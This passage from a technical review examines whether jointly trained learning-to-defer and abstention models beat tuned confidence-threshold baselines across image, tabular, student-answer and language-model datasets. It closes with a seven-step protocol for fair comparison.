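The other losses failed for different reasons. The asymmetric softmax damaged the classifier, whose accuracy fell to 68.0% with 32 experts. The cross-entropy classifier was right on 87.2% of images, but its system deferred about 70% of all images to much weaker experts. That system scored 19.6 points below the plain classifier, with 3.6 points due to a worse classifier and 16.0 due to poor deferral. PiCCE's system also did worse than its own classifier. Tuning an offset on validation data would have recovered the accuracy lost to poor deferral, because the search includes the option of never deferring. Without such tuning, both joint losses and comparison rules can look worse than they are.

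### Human annotators and forest data

In a second test, on CIFAR-10H, Montreuil and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only a final linear layer. With separate outputs, the labels and the experts then share no trainable parameters, so minimising the joint loss is the same as independently fitting a linear classifier and a set of linear predictors of expert correctness. The method in this test is in effect the separately trained comparison rule that the tables otherwise lack.

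It scored 96.0% with five annotators, 95.8% with ten and 96.1% with 20. The best of the other joint losses scored 95.9%, 95.7% and 95.6%, and results varied by 0.3 to 0.6 points between draws of annotators, so the methods were nearly tied. The classifier alone was right on 88.9% of images, but deferring every image scored about 95%, so the system gained close to one point over that. With 20 annotators, the asymmetric softmax deferred almost every image, so it still scored 94.9% even though its classifier's average accuracy had fallen to 47.0%.

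The third test used Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, with five pretrained models as experts. The loss with separate outputs reached a system accuracy of 93.4%, compared with 92.9% for the plain classifier and 90.8% for the next-best joint loss. Its classifier accuracy was 94.1%.

Montreuil and colleagues define classifier accuracy as accuracy on all cases, including those the system defers. The system would therefore have scored 94.1% if it had never deferred, and deferral lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points. It sent 29% of cases to the expert models, which must have been about 2.4 points less accurate on them than the classifier. One possible cause is that the expert models were trained on the same data, which would make them look more accurate during training than they are on new cases. A tuned offset could have prevented the drop in accuracy.

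The jointly trained classifier was 1.2 points more accurate than the plain one. Learning to predict when five other models are right may have given the shared layers useful information about the forest types. Joint training therefore helped, but it made the classifier more accurate overall instead of specialising it in the cases it keeps.

### Do real teams have this many redundant experts?

In the CIFAR-10 test, one random number per image determines which experts are right. Whenever a weaker expert is right, every stronger one is too, and no expert has a speciality, so the ideal system would consult only the best one. Real radiologists often miss the same difficult films, but their mistakes overlap only partly, and some are better at particular diseases.

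The CIFAR-10H test is less realistic than it sounds because most of its "human" answers are artificial. The dataset has about fifty labels per image from roughly 2,700 workers, so the average worker labelled fewer than 200 of the 10,000 images. Montreuil and colleagues generated the missing answers.

MiceBone is better evidence, because all eight annotators labelled every image. Going from two annotators to eight raised the cross-entropy loss's error by 1.6 points, compared with 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 when going from eight simulated experts to 32. So underfitting also occurs with real people, though it probably matters less for a team of ordinary size than the simulations suggest.

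Accurate experts are enough to put extra weight on easy cases, even if they aren't redundant. If eight radiologists are each right on 85% of films, an average of 6.8 are right on each film, so the cross-entropy loss weights the average film 7.8 times as heavily as ordinary training does. With one radiologist, the weight is at most two.

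## What happened when models trained to abstain were compared with confidence thresholds?

In the deferral experiments, the expert, the classifier and the deferral rule all affect the score, so it is hard to tell where a gain came from. Selective classification has no expert. The model either answers or abstains, and it is scored only on the cases it answers. This tests one part of the deferral question, whether a learned "abstain" output identifies the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does.

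The usual measure is the selective error, the error rate on the answered cases, at a given coverage. Suppose the other films go to a radiologist who is right on the same share e of every type of film. At coverage c, system accuracy is then

c × (1 − selective error) + (1 − c) × e.

At a fixed coverage, the method with the lowest selective error also gives the most accurate team. For such a radiologist, ranking cases by the classifier's true chance of being right is optimal. Abstention training can therefore help only if the classifier's confidence scores rank cases badly, or if the training also improves its answers.

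### How networks learn to abstain

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compared ordinary training to studying all ten topics for an exam that lets students choose five questions. Their network has one output for the label and another, g(x), between 0 and 1, for whether to answer. For a target coverage c, the selective loss is

(Σ g(x) × log loss) / (Σ g(x)) + 32 × max(0, c − average g)².

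The first part is the average log loss over the cases the network answers. The second is a penalty for answering too few. If the target is 80% and the average g is 70%, the penalty is 0.32. A third output is trained to label every image, and its loss makes up half of the total. Without it, the network would focus on a subset of images before it had learned useful features.

Deep Gamblers, another method from 2019, adds "abstain" as an extra label and minimises −log(p_y + p_abstain / o), where p_y is the probability of the correct label. This loss resembles the 2023 deferral loss, but it gives the same partial credit, 1/o, for abstaining on any image, while the deferral loss gives full credit for deferring only on images the expert got right.

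Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, also use an extra label, but let the credit for abstaining depend on the image:

−t log p_y − (1 − t) log p_abstain.

The weight t starts at 1, so training begins as usual. Later, t becomes a running average of the probability the network gives to the correct label, so the abstention output learns from the network's own past confidence. If that probability stays at 20% for an image and each update keeps 90% of the old average, t falls to 0.48 after ten updates. The loss for that image is then lowest when the network puts 52% on "abstain".

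The table gives the selective error on CIFAR-10 in per cent, as Huang and colleagues reported it.

| Coverage | Own-confidence threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv report most gains as relative reductions in error, which look large when few errors remain. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet's 24% reduction means about seven fewer errors among the 7,000 images answered. On photographs of house numbers at 95% coverage, SelectiveNet and the confidence threshold performed equally well.

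Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested whether the coverage a network trains for matters. They trained five networks for different coverages and adjusted each one's threshold to reach the other four. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error of 0.79%, slightly below the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. Larger moves did more harm. At 70%, the network trained for 90% had an error of 0.51%, worse than the plain threshold, though its results varied a lot between runs. So part of SelectiveNet's gain does not come from specializing in the examples it will answer.

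### A better classifier or better abstention?

At 95% coverage, self-adaptive training has an error rate 1.18 points lower than the threshold's. But its classifier already had a lower error rate without abstention, 6.05% against 6.79%. Huang and colleagues copied the other methods' results from the original papers instead of rerunning them, so differences in training could also have contributed.

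Rabanser and Papernot use an upper bound that helps separate the two effects. If a classifier has overall accuracy a and answers a fraction c of cases, its accuracy on those cases cannot exceed a/c. At 95% coverage, even with perfect ranking, the ordinary classifier would have an error of 1.88% and the self-adaptive one 1.11%. About 0.78 points of the self-adaptive classifier's 1.18-point lead therefore come from making fewer mistakes overall, and about 0.40 from ranking them better.

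Counting images gives the same split. Out of 10,000 test images, the ordinary classifier gets 679 wrong, and its threshold removes 247 of those mistakes by rejecting 500 images. The self-adaptive classifier gets 605 wrong, and its abstention output removes 285. It ends with 112 fewer mistakes than the ordinary classifier, 74 because it made fewer before abstaining and 38 because abstaining removed more.

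The split is less informative at low coverage. Below about 93% coverage, either classifier could in principle reach zero error, so the calculation attributes the whole lead to ranking, although having fewer mistakes to reject also helps. Even at 95% coverage, the better ranking may not come from the abstention output, because the new classifier's ordinary confidence might rank its mistakes just as well.

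The SelectiveNet results cannot be split this way because the accuracy of SelectiveNet's own classifier on all images is missing. The table lists 6.79% at full coverage for both SelectiveNet and the threshold, and the original paper reports the same spread between runs for both, so this figure is probably the ordinary network's error.

### Putting a threshold on the same classifier

In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), Feng and colleagues made the missing comparison by training networks with the abstention losses and then testing two ways to decide when to answer. One used the learned abstention output, and the other ignored it and used the largest softmax probability among the real labels. Both used the same classifier, so any difference in selective error came from how they ranked the inputs. The softmax threshold did better at every coverage on every dataset they tested.

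The abstention losses produced good classifiers, but the outputs built to decide when to abstain ranked cases worse than the classifiers' own confidence. The 38 extra mistakes removed in the self-adaptive example are therefore not evidence for the abstention output, since a threshold on the same classifier might have removed more. Feng and colleagues also proposed a penalty on the spread of the predicted probabilities, which pushes the network towards confident labels. They argued that the extra label could make a network overfit to easy images.

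*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2024) supports the same conclusion for classifiers trained without any abstention loss. It divides each image's logits by their overall size and uses the largest result as the confidence score. With this fix, a classifier's selective classification performance depended almost entirely on its accuracy.

### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 20 image and 24 tabular datasets, at seven coverages from 70% to 99%. The study tuned the main methods with 20 trials each and reused those settings for close variants. To compare datasets of different difficulty, it divided each selective error by the error from always predicting the most common label.

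| Method | Two labels, 99% coverage | Two labels, 70% | More labels, 99% | More labels, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, softmax threshold | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network, softmax threshold | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Separate error predictor (REG) | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The two softmax thresholds had the lowest average errors on both types of task. Deep Gamblers was one of the two worst methods on two-label data, with an error of 0.564 at 70% coverage. The error predictor in the last row is a staged method that trains the classifier on half of the data and uses the other half to learn where the classifier errs. Its error is already higher at 99% coverage, when it abstains on only 1% of inputs, so some of the gap comes from a weaker classifier. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, self-adaptive training benefited from a stronger classifier.

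Pugnana and colleagues then ranked the methods and used the Friedman and Nemenyi tests to check whether average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. The ensemble with a softmax threshold always ranked first, but the top group contained between 8 and 14 methods with no significant differences among them.

Their results support a weaker conclusion than Feng and colleagues' did. The learned selection output had no general advantage over confidence, but it was not always worse. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the best methods at least once when it used its own selection output, but never when it used a softmax threshold. With the added penalty, it was significantly worse at least once with both scores. Self-adaptive training was never significantly worse with either score.

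A lack of significant differences does not prove the methods are equal. Pugnana and colleagues used one architecture and one data split per dataset, and estimated uncertainty by resampling only the test cases. The ensemble requires ten networks, but SelectiveNet also takes a lot of computation because it needs a new network for each target coverage.

Neither approach worked well on very unfamiliar inputs. When Pugnana and colleagues tested the image models on random pixels, which a model should always reject, the softmax ensemble still answered 35% of them on average. An ensemble that abstained according to the spread of its predicted probabilities answered 22%. More recently, *Know When to Abstain* (2025) used abstention scores based on likelihood ratios, which need no special training. These scores beat existing baselines on image and language tasks when the type of input changed.

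### Joint training on students' answers

The benchmark contained no text, but Li and Passonneau (2024), in *Joint Training for Selective Prediction*, tested joint training on four collections of students' written answers to science and statistics questions. One network grades the answer, and another decides whether to defer it to a human. They trained each network separately for ten epochs, then trained the two together. The reward was 0.5 for keeping a correct grade, 0.4 for deferring a wrong one, 0.1 for deferring a correct one and zero for keeping a wrong one.

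Li and Passonneau scored every deferred answer as correct, so deferring more can only raise the score. This makes the task close to selective classification with a perfect human added. On one collection, the threshold they chose on validation data deferred every answer, which gave 100% accuracy.

The table shows results on BEETLE, a set of answers about electricity, for a classifier designed to grade short answers.

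| Method | Deferral rate | Classifier alone | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-confidence threshold | 2.63% | 79.35% | 80.74% |
| Logistic regression | 8.64% | 79.35% | 83.89% |
| Separately trained deferral network | 7.76% | 79.35% | 83.39% |
| Joint training | 8.20% | 80.43% | 85.33% |

The joint system leads the threshold by 4.6 points, but it defers three times as many answers. The logistic regression is a better comparison because it defers only slightly more answers than the joint system. This staged rule uses the classifier's predicted label, its probabilities and its training accuracy on the question. The joint system leads it by 1.4 points, of which 1.1 come from the better classifier. Only about 0.4 points come from deferring more wrong grades.

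The two systems deferred at nearly the same rate on a collection of physics answers when the classifier was BERT, a general-purpose language model. The confidence threshold scored 82.44% while deferring 5.90% of the answers, and the jointly trained system scored 82.63% while deferring 5.42%. About 62% of the deferred grades were wrong in both systems, so the learned deferral network was no better than the threshold at finding mistakes.

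Joint training improved the classifier in six of eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Part of this gain may come from additional training, because Li and Passonneau do not say whether they trained the standalone classifiers for the same number of epochs. They also tried hundreds of reward settings and tuned the loss weights for each dataset.

### Language models that learn to say "I don't know"

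Developers can also train a language model to abstain from questions it would probably get wrong. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this training with confidence thresholds on three models and three sets of factual questions. They began with TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For each comparison, they set the threshold on the original model to match TruthRL's coverage.

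They then split the selective error into two abilities. If the original model's error is r₀ and coverage is c,

selective error = r₀ / c − A − ((1 − c) / c) × D.

Here A is the number of wrong answers that training corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of answered questions. D is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 20 questions, 15 of which it had gotten wrong, and among the other 80 it corrects four more answers than it makes wrong. That leaves 21 mistakes among 80 answers, or 26%.

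With a simple confidence score based on the probability of the answer's words, D averaged 59.5%, far below TruthRL's 84.3%. D rose to 84.6% when Zhang and colleagues instead used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. TruthRL still had a lower error on average because it answered better, with A averaging about 5 points. Comparing TruthRL only with the weaker confidence score would have made its training look useful for deciding when to abstain.

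Zhang and colleagues next trained the models only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold afterwards. A small predictor computed the confidence score from the model's internal activations. At matched coverage, this method's mean error was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than two other abstention methods'. However, it beat TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

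Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence less informative, so Zhang and colleagues had to refit the predictor on the newly trained model. They could still change coverage freely by moving the threshold. TruthRL's coverage barely changed, even when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. The learned methods in the glaucoma study behaved similarly.

### What carries over to deferral

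These experiments address only one side of the comparison rule, the estimate of how likely the classifier is to be right. If the confidence score is good, that estimate rarely needs a separate abstention output. Researchers could test a joint deferral model the same way, by keeping its classifier, replacing its deferral output with a tuned comparison rule, and seeing whether system accuracy falls.

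A method can be excellent at abstaining but poor at deferring, because deferral also depends on the expert's accuracy, which selective classification doesn't consider. In the example with three groups of films, abstaining on the blurred third raises the classifier's accuracy on the films it still classifies from 75.0% to 82.5%. Sending those films to the radiologist lowers system accuracy to 71.7%.

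Training a specialised classifier can also gain less with abstention than with deferral to an expert, because an abstaining classifier keeps the cases on which it is already most reliable. On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, the ordinary classifier's mistakes on the images it answers make up 0.84% of all images, so no training method could remove more than that. With an expert, the classifier may have to keep hard cases because the expert is worse at them. In the films example, the comparison rule leaves the classifier with the routine and blurred films, and its mistakes on them make up 15% of all films.

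## Which reporting choices change the size of the gap?

The same joint model can show very different gains over the same confidence baseline, depending on whether researchers tune the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a comparison rule that scores 90.0% without calibration or an offset, and the joint model scores 91.5%, a gain of 1.5 points. If tuning the rule on validation data raises its score to 91.2%, the gain falls by 80%, to 0.3 points.

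### What five papers report

The table below covers five hand-picked deferral papers from 2020 to 2026, so it can't show how common each practice is. Two of them, by Mozannar and Sontag and by Mozannar and colleagues, introduced joint losses that later papers often use for comparison. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) tested seven existing systems in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* without proposing a new one. The two papers from 2026, by Liu and colleagues and by Montreuil and colleagues (*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*), proposed losses for deferring to several experts.

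Mozannar and Sontag appear in two rows because they treated their baselines differently on photographs and on chest X-rays. "Not described" means the paper's account of the experiment does not mention a step, though the researchers may have taken it.

| Paper | Confidence baseline | Calibrated? | Threshold or offset tuned? | Tuned for the joint method | Human alone, classifier alone | Deferral rates matched? |
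|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag, photographs | Comparison rule | Not described | Not described | α, on CIFAR-10 | Human on CIFAR-10H, classifier on the other two | No |
| Mozannar and Sontag, chest X-rays | Both rules | Yes | Varied over all rates | α, for each condition | Both, as the ends of curves | Yes |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Both rules | Not described | Threshold yes, offset not described | α and a threshold | Both, in plots | In curves only |
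| Palomba and colleagues | Both rules | Not described | Yes, for nine target rates | The same thresholds; α not described | Both | Yes, approximately |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | None | – | – | Not described in the main text | Neither in the main tables | No |
| Montreuil and colleagues | None | – | – | A weight and the training epoch, on the images used for the results | Classifier; experts' accuracy set by design on CIFAR-10 | No |

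Only the chest X-ray experiment combines a calibrated baseline with matched deferral rates. The two 2026 papers compare joint losses with one another, so their gaps can't show whether joint training beats a confidence baseline.

### Tuning one method and not the other

Lowering α in the 2020 cross-entropy loss makes the system defer more often, and changing the offset in the comparison rule can do the same. If researchers search over α but leave the rule's offset at zero, they adjust the deferral rate of only one method. On CIFAR-10, using α = 0.5 instead of 1 raised Mozannar and Sontag's average lead from about half a point to one point.

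The size of the gap also depends on which data the researchers use to search for settings. Suppose four settings of a joint model all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the researchers report whichever scores highest on 2,000 test images. Each score has a standard error of 0.67 points. If the four scores varied independently, the highest would overstate the true accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Scores on the same test images tend to rise and fall together, so the real bias is smaller, but it still favors the joint model over a baseline with only one setting. Choosing the setting on validation data removes this bias from the test score.

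Curves of accuracy against deferral rate can hide a similar choice. Mozannar and Sontag, and later Mozannar and colleagues, drew theirs by sorting the test cases. Two methods can be compared fairly at the same deferral rate on such curves, because both get their cut-offs the same way, but comparing the curves' highest points amounts to choosing each threshold with the test labels, which a hospital could not do.

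The gap can also change considerably depending on how results are summarized across deferral rates. In Mozannar and Sontag's main X-ray test, the joint model's average lead in AU-ROC over the comparison rule across the five conditions was 0.027 at the curves' highest points, but 0.015 when averaged over all deferral rates. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the methods must give the same results when the human reads every film.

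### Which deferral rate?

Which method scores higher can depend on the deferral rate a paper reports. Palomba and colleagues compared the asymmetric softmax, a joint loss, with an own-confidence threshold on CIFAR-10H. With a target of deferring half the images, the joint loss scored 97.1% and the threshold 96.6%, a lead of 0.5 points for the joint loss. With a target of 20%, which suits a human with less time, the joint loss scored 96.7% and the threshold 97.7%, a lead of 1.0 point for the threshold.

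If each method uses its own deferral rate, the comparison shows which system is most accurate when human time is free. Comparing methods at the same rate is also useful, but a table that mixes the two comparisons is hard to interpret, as with the 48% and 21% deferral rates in Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10H experiment.

### Which network and training?

Researchers also have to decide what counts as equal resources. A comparison rule with two full networks has about twice as many parameters as a joint model with one. Halving the size of both networks would equalise the total but would also weaken the baseline's classifier.

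Pretraining can matter even more. In the skin-lesion test by Bary and colleagues, starting from a trained classifier raised the learned method's accuracy by about four to six points. Mozannar and Sontag kept training length equal on chest X-rays. They trained the baselines for four ordinary epochs, and the joint model for three ordinary epochs followed by one with the joint loss.

Using the same training settings for every method can still be unfair to one of them. Palomba and colleagues took their settings for real data from earlier papers. On chest X-rays, the classifier trained with the asymmetric softmax was right only 51.2% of the time on its own, while the two ordinary classifiers reached 84.2% and 84.8%. The joint method may need different settings, so undertuning can make joint training look worse as well as better.

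### Which expert?

A threshold on the classifier's own confidence is an especially weak baseline when the expert is a specialist. In Palomba and colleagues' synthetic test, the expert was better than the classifier on some cases and worse on others, and all models were linear. At the best of the listed deferral rates, the threshold scored 82.5%, the comparison rule 85.3% and the best joint loss 90.0%. Using the comparison rule as the baseline instead of the threshold cuts the joint loss's lead from 7.5 points to 4.7, a 37% reduction. Calibrating the comparison rule might reduce the lead further.

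Simulated experts whose accuracy depends on the category, like those used with CIFAR-10, tend to enlarge the gap. Real people's accuracy varies much less from category to category. Mozannar and Sontag found that the accuracy of CIFAR-10H's human labels ranged from 90.5% to 97.9% across the ten categories.

If a simulated expert is perfect on five of ten categories, a jointly trained classifier can ignore those five and concentrate on the rest. Ignoring a whole category gains much less when the expert is a real person, because a good classifier may be about as accurate as the person on that category. Mistakes that depend on the category are also easy to predict from the image, unlike mistakes that come from tiredness or a missing patient history.

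### How much does deferral itself add?

Even a fair comparison of two systems doesn't show how much either one gains from deferring. Palomba and colleagues treat this gain as a causal effect, using methods that economists and medical researchers use to evaluate policies and drugs. The treatment is sending a case to the human, and the two potential outcomes are whether the classifier would be right and whether the human would be right. The effect of deferring a case is +1 if only the human is right, −1 if only the classifier is right, and 0 otherwise.

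In their first scenario, researchers can run the classifier on every case, including the deferred ones. An online platform that wants to check its own hate-speech filter could do this. The researchers then know both outcomes for every deferred case, and the average effect is

effect on deferred cases = human accuracy on them − classifier accuracy on them.

The effect is related to system accuracy by

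system accuracy − classifier's accuracy on all cases = deferral rate × effect on deferred cases.

If a hospital defers 10% of its films and the radiologist is 30 points more accurate than the classifier on them, the system's accuracy rises by three points. Readers can calculate the effect if a paper gives the system's accuracy, its classifier's accuracy without deferral and the deferral rate.

In the second scenario, each case has only one answer, from either the classifier or the human. This could happen in an outside audit if a company won't share the classifier's answers for deferred cases. Palomba and colleagues then use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and below a cut-off. A film barely above the deferral threshold should be much like one barely below it, except that a doctor reads the first and the classifier labels the second. They fit a line to the accuracy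 on each side, giving more weight to nearby cases, and measure the jump between the two lines at the threshold.

This estimate is valid only if the human's and the classifier's accuracy would both change smoothly around the threshold, which could fail if doctors make a special effort on deferred films. It also applies only to cases near the threshold, but those are the cases that matter for tuning. A positive jump means the human is better there, so deferring slightly more would raise accuracy, while a negative jump means the system should defer slightly less. At the best threshold, the jump should be close to zero.

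### What the causal estimates found

Palomba and colleagues tested the seven systems on synthetic points, CIFAR-10H, galaxies, hate-speech tweets and chest X-rays. They set thresholds on validation data for deferral rates from 10% to 90%. They ran 665 significance tests, so they required a p-value below 0.000075 for each.

On tweets, the 2023 joint loss had an effect of 29.5 points when it deferred about 10% of cases, compared with 3.1 points when it deferred everything. It was therefore good at finding the tweets on which the human would help most. Its jump at the 10% threshold was 34.8 points, which suggests that it should have deferred more. Accuracy supports this, rising from 90.8% at that threshold to 93.0% with a target of 30%.

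The same link between the jump and the best threshold appeared in the synthetic data. For the asymmetric softmax, the jump was −35.6 points at a deferral rate of 80% and +48.5 points at 40%, and system accuracy was highest at a deferral rate of 60%. On real data, few jumps were significant, partly because the test sets had only about 900 to 5,000 cases.

Deferral generally had positive effects, but galaxies were the exception. The human was right on only 74.3% of them, while the comparison rule's classifier alone was right on 84.3%. Deferring the most promising 10% had an estimated effect of 9.6 points, which was not significant. Still, the estimate is compatible with a useful gain, and system accuracy rose by one point, so Palomba and colleagues go too far when they conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation here.

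They also found a significant effect on X-rays for men but not for women, which they interpret as a benefit for men only. With a target of deferring 20% of films, the 2023 joint loss had an effect of 26.2 points for men and 14.5 for women. However, the reported p-values imply a standard error of about seven points for the 11.7-point difference, so the data do not clearly show that the effects differ.

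The effect on deferred cases is also a poor way to rank systems. On X-rays with a target deferral rate of 10%, the asymmetric softmax had by far the largest effect, 88.7 points, and the lowest system accuracy, 63.2%. The effect was so large because its classifier was poor, so handing films to a radiologist helped a lot. To compare joint and staged training, researchers still need system accuracy at similar deferral rates.

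The formula that relates the effect to system accuracy can also show whether the deferral rates match. On galaxies, the own-confidence threshold gave the human's accuracy, 74.3%, at target deferral rates of 70%, 80% and 90%. The reported effects imply that the system deferred every galaxy at all three targets. Palomba and colleagues found that scores on this dataset bunch around one value, which makes it difficult for a threshold to separate the cases.

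The next table gives the highest system accuracy at any of the listed rates. The confidence column shows the better of the two simple rules, and the joint column shows the best of four joint losses.

| Dataset | Human alone | Best confidence rule | Best joint loss | Joint lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear models | 77.2% | 85.3% | 90.0% | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10H | 95.8% | 97.8% | 97.6% | −0.2 |
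| Galaxies | 74.3% | 85.6% | 85.3% | −0.3 |
| Tweets | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 0.2 |

These figures come from one split of each dataset, and choosing each side's best result on the test data favours the side with more methods. On X-rays, a difference of 0.2 points is about two films. There is therefore no clear winner on the four real datasets, but joint training has a substantial lead with linear models on synthetic data.

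### When is a small gap more than chance?

In the earlier example, the joint model scored 91.5% and the tuned rule 91.2%. If both were tested on the same 2,000 films, the gap of 0.3 points is six films. If researchers treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of films, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points.

A paired comparison is more precise because it uses only the films on which exactly one system is right. Suppose that, out of 2,000 films, only the joint model is right on 33 and only the rule is right on 27. The joint model then leads by 0.3 points, with a standard error of approximately √(33 + 27) / 2,000, or 0.39 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.1 points, so the data are compatible with a small advantage for either system. With the same rate of disagreement, it would take about 13,000 films for the interval around a 0.3-point gap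 to exclude zero.

This interval does not include variation from randomness in training, and Palomba and colleagues' results suggest how large that variation can be. Their two confidence baselines used the same kind of classifier and training settings, so without deferral they should have been about equally accurate, but their accuracies differed by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the five datasets. Randomness in training, or in which epoch the researchers kept, could explain the difference. One training run per method is therefore not enough to establish a gap of 0.3 points.

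### Costs that accuracy tables leave out

Joint training can be worthwhile even when it adds no accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag's method runs one network, while a comparison rule with two separate networks needs roughly twice as much computation per case. The difference hardly matters for a hospital with a few hundred X-rays a day, but it could matter for a platform that screens millions of posts. With α = 1, the network also learns when to defer from the joint loss, so a separate tuning step is optional.

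Much of this saving disappears when researchers tune the joint model for accuracy. Training from scratch for each value of α takes a full run, whereas tuning an offset takes one pass through the validation cases. Mozannar and Sontag suggest a search that takes less compute. They train once on about 80% of the training data, then, for each value of α, fine-tune on the remaining 20% and choose a deferral threshold on validation data. They found that this often works as well as retraining from scratch, but it still includes the threshold step that joint training was supposed to avoid.

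Staged training can also take little compute if the second model is a small add-on to the classifier, as in Raghu and colleagues' retinal test. A threshold on the classifier's own confidence needs no second model, so it is the simpler choice where it is as accurate as the joint model. Extra compute is a good reason to report compute alongside accuracy, but not to leave out the staged baseline.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

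1. Give every method the same training data, pretraining and type of classifier. If the joint method gets four training runs to search over α, give the comparison rule four runs to improve its two models.
2. Choose all settings on validation data, including the calibration, the offset, α and every threshold. Use the test data only for the final scores.
3. Include both confidence baselines: a tuned own-confidence threshold and a calibrated comparison rule with a tuned offset.
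4. Report the accuracy of the human alone and of an ordinary classifier alone, so that readers can check every system against the floor.
5. Compare methods at several matched deferral rates and give the rates they actually reach on the test data. Separately, report each method at the rate that did best on validation data.
6. For each baseline, report the paired difference from the joint model on the same test cases, with a 95% interval. Repeat the training with several random seeds and show how much the difference varies.
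7. State how many training runs each method used and how much computation it needs per case.
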